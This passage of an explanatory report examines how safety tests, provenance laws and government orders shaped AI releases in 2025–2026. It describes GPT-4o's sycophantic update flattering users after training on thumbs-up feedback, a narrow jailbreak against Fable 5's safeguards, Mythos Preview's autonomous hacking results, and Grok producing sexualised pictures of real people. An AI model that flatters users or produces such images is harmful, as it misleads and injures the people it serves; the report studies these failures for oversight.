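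Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act duties it helps companies meet are mandatory. The Act also lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. A bad test result could therefore lead a public authority to stop a release in the EU, although the company makes the first judgement.

The US government has a narrower programme. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed a framework for measuring, before public release, whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. An executive order of June 2 had called for the framework. Companies can decline the tests.

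### Provenance as a duty attached to the release

Provenance plays almost no part in the three companies' frameworks. OpenAI mentions C2PA only when explaining why it handles political persuasion outside the framework. Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation, but its examples of safeguards include monitoring, user checks and jailbreak repairs, not watermarks. The main requirements for provenance come from laws, which generally regulate how a company marks its product's output rather than whether it can release the product.

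Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires machine-readable marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The duty does not cover tools that only help with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input. It has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 set a deadline of December 2 for systems already on the market.

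A voluntary code of practice is meant to explain how companies can comply. Its first draft, from December 2025, called for several layers of marking because no single technique was sufficient. Article 50 also requires organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose them, but someone who posts one in a purely personal capacity doesn't have to. So if a resident shares the fake picture of the collapsed bridge with the neighbours, the main safeguard the law provides is the chatbot company's mark.

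California's AI Transparency Act applies to image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must embed hidden information about the content's origin, give users the option of a visible notice and offer a free detection tool. Large platforms must start showing users provenance information in 2027.

China's rules, in force since September 2025, go further. Providers must add both a notice that people can see or hear and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn viewers when they find it or otherwise suspect that content is AI-made. A provider can give a copy without the visible notice to a user who asks for one, but must first explain the user's responsibilities and then keep a record for at least six months.

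Whether such laws would help with a particular deception depends on their scope. Fábrega and colleagues examined 43 American and European bills and laws on the subject, most of them American. Seven had been enacted by early January 2025. One American bill covered only deceptive images, audio or video of an individual, so it would not have applied to a picture of a bridge. Another covered anything made with synthetic media, whether deceptive or not.

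A company that cannot mark its output may have to delay a launch in the EU or China, but the laws there set no minimum share of edited copies in which a detector must find the mark. Words such as "robust" leave room for argument, whereas a capability threshold is meant to describe a test result that would change the release decision.

NIST's 2024 profile suggests that organisations test provenance methods by measuring how reliable watermarks, signatures and fingerprints are, including their false positive and false negative rates, and by checking whether users can understand where content came from. It also suggests real-time monitoring to confirm that the methods still work after release. The profile sets no pass mark, but a company can set its own.

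### Reviewing the chatbot

When the hypothetical company from the first section decides whether to release its chatbot, company frameworks like those above would apply to its chemistry results. They would not apply to a nude picture of a classmate or a dangerous answer about medicines, because neither could kill thousands of people. The company therefore needs to write its own limits for everyday harms before anyone sees the results.

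Suppose it has set a limit of 0.1 per cent for dangerous answers about medicines, and its tests have produced these findings:

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| A red-teamer repeatedly got a nude picture of a real person | Block image generation until a repair survives a retest |
| 40 of 2,000 medicine questions got dangerous answers | Block free answers about medicines |
| With safeguards off, the model answered 80 of 100 dangerous chemistry questions correctly | Block release until experts have attacked the safeguards |
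| 3 of 200 summaries of doctors' letters contained an invented diagnosis | Release, but not for medical records |
| A detector found the watermark in 99% of compressed pictures and 60% of AI-edited ones | Release with the mark, and word the checker's results carefully |
| No test covered months of daily use by lonely teenagers | Monitor after release |

One reproducible nude picture is enough to block image generation, because the harm is serious and other people could use the same method. Once the company has dealt with the other blocking findings, it could release the chatbot without images while its developers fix the problem.

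The medicine result is 20 times the limit. Instead of waiting for a better model, the company could have the chatbot answer questions about doses with approved text and a suggestion to ask a pharmacist. The company should then test the changed system with new questions. By the rule of three, about 3,000 independent questions with no dangerous answers would indicate that the rate is below the limit.

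Because of the chemistry score, experts need enough time to look for a universal jailbreak. If they find one in ten minutes, the release should wait. If they need many hours, the company still has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and should explain its reasons in a safety case.

Three invented diagnoses in 200 letters are consistent with a true rate between about 0.3 and 4.3 per cent. That is too uncertain and potentially too high for a clinic, but the company could still release the chatbot for tasks such as writing birthday cards. It can forbid medical use in its terms and look for customers who ignore the ban. If the bank from the first section builds an assistant on the same model, its contract should require new tests with the bank's own instructions and filters.

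The watermark result does not justify holding back the pictures, because releasing them without a mark would leave people no better off. But given that result, when the public checker finds no mark, it should show the newspaper editor the message "no mark from this company found" and add that the picture may still be AI-made. The company should repeat the test whenever a popular new image-editing program appears.

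The company has no test result on heavy use by teenagers to compare with a limit, so it has to decide before the launch what to measure and how to respond. It might review a sample of long-running conversations each week, with privacy protections, and restrict late-night use by minors if signs of dependence pass a set level. Whoever can impose that restriction should not have a bonus that depends on how many hours people spend with the chatbot.

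## Have test results changed what was released?

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of its test results, one of the clearest public cases of testing changing a release. In other well-known cases from 2025 and 2026, companies changed or restricted a product because of users' reactions, pressure from regulators or intervention by the US government.

### An update that flattered its users

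On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. For example, it might have praised someone who wrote that they were about to quit their job in a rage.

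Before the launch, automated tests of the model's behaviour had mostly looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while others kept the old one, and those who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers, who spend time chatting with each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style and did not identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no test for it in its release process.

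The company had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on its testers' impressions. It launched the update because users had reacted well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The software developer Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the testers.

The A/B test was badly suited to detecting flattery. One of its measures was how often users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and OpenAI had also used such clicks to train the update. The company believes this feedback, together with other changes, weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. If users reward replies that agree with them, a model can do better in an A/B test by flattering them.

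It is less clear how much weight the testers' unease deserved at the time. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it does not say in its account how often testers had been uneasy about an update that turned out to be harmless. If they often had, their unease about this one was weak evidence of a problem.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B test looked good. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Provenance played no part, because users knew that the replies came from ChatGPT.

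### A model for partners only

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. According to the model's system card, Anthropic first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's systems, which it had never done before using a model internally. Later tests showed that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's developers) in major operating systems and web browsers with little human help.

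Ordinary benchmarks were too easy to show how capable Mythos Preview was. It solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from a public hacking benchmark in each of ten attempts. In a harder test, it had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. It did this reliably, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws, but it still beat the earlier models when Anthropic removed those two flaws. The test also left out some of Firefox's normal defences.

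Government testers also found a large improvement. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. But the network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

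Anthropic gave access only to organisations that could use the model to repair important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, whose thresholds do not cover cyberattacks, did not require any of this. Anthropic's leaders chose to restrict the model. The case is therefore good evidence that test results can change a release, but not that written thresholds do.

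Some critics doubt that the model was as exceptional as Anthropic suggested. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport describes an experiment in which the security expert Stanislav Fort tested whether eight existing models could find a flaw that Anthropic had publicised. All eight found it. The head of Hugging Face also reported that small, cheap models recovered much of the same analysis when given the highlighted flaws. Attackers may therefore already have had some of the ability that Anthropic was withholding. But recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is easier than finding it in a whole operating system, and turning it into a working attack takes further skill.

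Anthropic also had something to gain, since announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is good publicity for it. The company planned to charge participants once their free use ran out, but it gave up sales to everyone else.

The roughly 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations. By June it had released Claude Fable 5, a public version with extra safeguards, while the less restricted Mythos 5 initially went to selected partners, according to *Behold Mythos!*. The public therefore waited about two months for access. Provenance had no role here either, because a security flaw is just as dangerous whether a person or a model found it.

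### Two interventions from Washington

On June 12, soon after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for everyone.

The tests before the release gave no sign of this. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government itself had helped to test Fable's safeguards, along with the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's staff. They spent thousands of hours in total and found no universal jailbreak.

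The order did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic believed the concern arose from a single narrow jailbreak, which involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. If that account is complete, the government gave more weight to one failure after the release than to thousands of hours of testing before it. But the government may have known something it did not share with the company.

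Anthropic supports giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases, but objected that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would set a standard no developer could meet. It later pointed out that the field has no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak (Anthropic). Without one, a company can call a jailbreak trivial while an official treats it as grounds for a recall.

To get the models back online, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. Researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic's account in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are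 back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government lifted its controls at the end of June.

This is an unusually well-documented example of a fault, a repair and a retest by an outsider. The retest may have helped to restore access, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear what had persuaded officials. The 99 per cent figure applies only to the technique in the report, so it does not show how well the filter stops other techniques.

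Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices cited security concerns and asked the company to limit the model to a small group of approved partners, a source told Axios. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On June 26, OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies, according to *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026).

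OpenAI's own rules did not require such a small release. The company had concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, was below its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of chip time for automated red-teaming.

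OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives two reasons for the limited launch. The first is that the government requested it. OpenAI complied but did not want this to become normal practice, because it kept useful tools from people, including those who defend computer systems. The second is that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way of using a model, and this uncertainty was a reason to release the model in phases. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. But OpenAI had just watched a rival lose two models and would have found it hard to refuse the request.

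Test results may have influenced both interventions, since officials had seen GPT-5.6 about a month before its launch. But the public record does not show that a better result on any particular test would have changed either decision. Provenance marks were irrelevant in both cases because the concern was what people could do with the models' help.

### Grok's pictures of real people

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised pictures of real people on the social network X. The British communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation on January 12. The reports that prompted it also concerned sexualised images of children, according to Computer Weekly. The research group AI Forensics had studied images from a collection of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok. It found that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal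 attire", and that 81 per cent of those showed people who appeared to be women. The figures do not measure how many of the people pictured had consented or how many images were illegal.

It is unclear what tests xAI ran on this feature before releasing it. Ofcom is investigating whether X reassessed the risks before making significant changes to its service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that Ofcom expects companies to test such models before deploying them and to restrict the manipulation of real people's pictures.

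Even a small test should have revealed the problem if ordinary requests worked at all often. If Grok complied with only one in 20 requests to undress someone in a photograph, a tester who made 59 independent requests would have had a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one such picture. The public evidence doesn't show whether xAI never tried this, which would mean its testing was inadequate, or tried it and released the feature anyway, which would mean the fault lay in the decision to release.

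Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, quotes a statement that "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts might sometimes have unexpected results and that the company fixes such bugs immediately. Such hacking could explain some of the images, but it is a less convincing explanation for the thousands of sexually suggestive ones reported in Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026).

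At first, X emphasised that it removed illegal content and suspended accounts, which happens only after someone has made an image. Late on January 14, xAI announced limits on image editing for all Grok users, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026). The limits seem to have been incomplete. Taylor Wessing cites reports that they covered Grok's public posts but not a separate Grok assistant on X, and that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still make pictures of real people in swimwear the next morning. Ofcom welcomed the change but continued its investigation.

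Grok's own account posted many of these pictures, so even a perfect watermark would have added nothing to what viewers knew about their origin. A woman whose photograph Grok has edited to make her appear undressed is harmed because the picture exists and other people can see it, and British rules on intimate images cover synthetic ones too. A watermark might help other websites recognise and remove copies, but people may already have seen or saved the picture by then, so preventing the harm required Grok to refuse to generate it.

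### What such cases can prove

These cases cannot show how often tests change a release, because not all of them become public. Suppose tests give developers 20 serious warnings in a year. The developers fix or delay the product in 15 cases and release it anyway in the other 5. If only 1 of the 15 changes becomes public, but 4 of the 5 releases cause a scandal, outsiders will think that developers acted on one warning in five instead of three in four.

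The bias can also make developers seem to act on warnings more often than they do. If they publicise 10 of the 15 changes and only one of the ignored warnings leads to visible harm, they will seem to have acted on 10 of 11 warnings. To find the true proportion, researchers would need a list of every model that companies tested, with its planned release date, test results and release decision. Companies could file the plans with an outside body before testing starts, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

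Withheld models are particularly hard to count. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz calls Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text generator, that a company initially kept from the public altogether, but outsiders can't count models that companies never announce. Even when a company discloses an unreleased model, as Anthropic did in its August 2026 risk report, the reason for holding it back could be safety, cost or timing.

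Cancelled releases are also too narrow a measure of whether tests matter. None of the six early red-teaming campaigns that Feffer and colleagues examined led to a cancelled release, but the companies did fix some problems. Fixes before launch may be the most common benefit of testing and the least visible, since users never see the faulty version.

Companies sometimes change products without properly telling their users. OpenAI did not proactively announce the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, because it expected the changes to be subtle. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic reversed hidden limits on what the model could do in June 2026, after researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Users who don't know that a company has limited a model cannot ask whether a test result justified the limit.

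Evidence can also remain secret after a company publishes its conclusion. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for automated research, partly because staff interviews indicated that human researchers had made the important advances. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public, because the details were commercially or scientifically sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

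Some releases begin before testing is complete or its results are public. Many of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when the company announced it on April 7. Anthropic's policy requires a risk analysis for such a model, and the analysis was late if giving partners access counts as a release. An outside test of the model's research ability was too short for many experiments, and Anthropic treated the result as a lower bound. Late in its testing, the company also discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

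OpenAI likewise continued testing GPT-5.6 during its limited launch and promised fuller results when the model became widely available. It is reasonable for OpenAI to defend learning from real use, since that revealed the flattery its tests had missed. But a staged release protects people only if the early stages are small and a bad result can stop the next one. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 met the first condition better than the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI fully rolled out in two days.

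Even a complete list of release decisions would not show how much harm those decisions prevented. The 10,000 flaws that Anthropic's partners found suggest that defenders made good use of their early access, but finding a flaw protects people only once someone repairs it. To estimate the benefit, researchers would need to know how many flaws the partners repaired before attackers could have found them, and what attackers would have done with a public Mythos Preview.

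They would also have to account for other companies' models. The UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, like Mythos Preview, had "substantially exceeded" the institute's expected trend in cyber ability, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack...*. GPT-5.5 was publicly available by June, and the more it could help attackers, the less harm Anthropic's restraint could have prevented.
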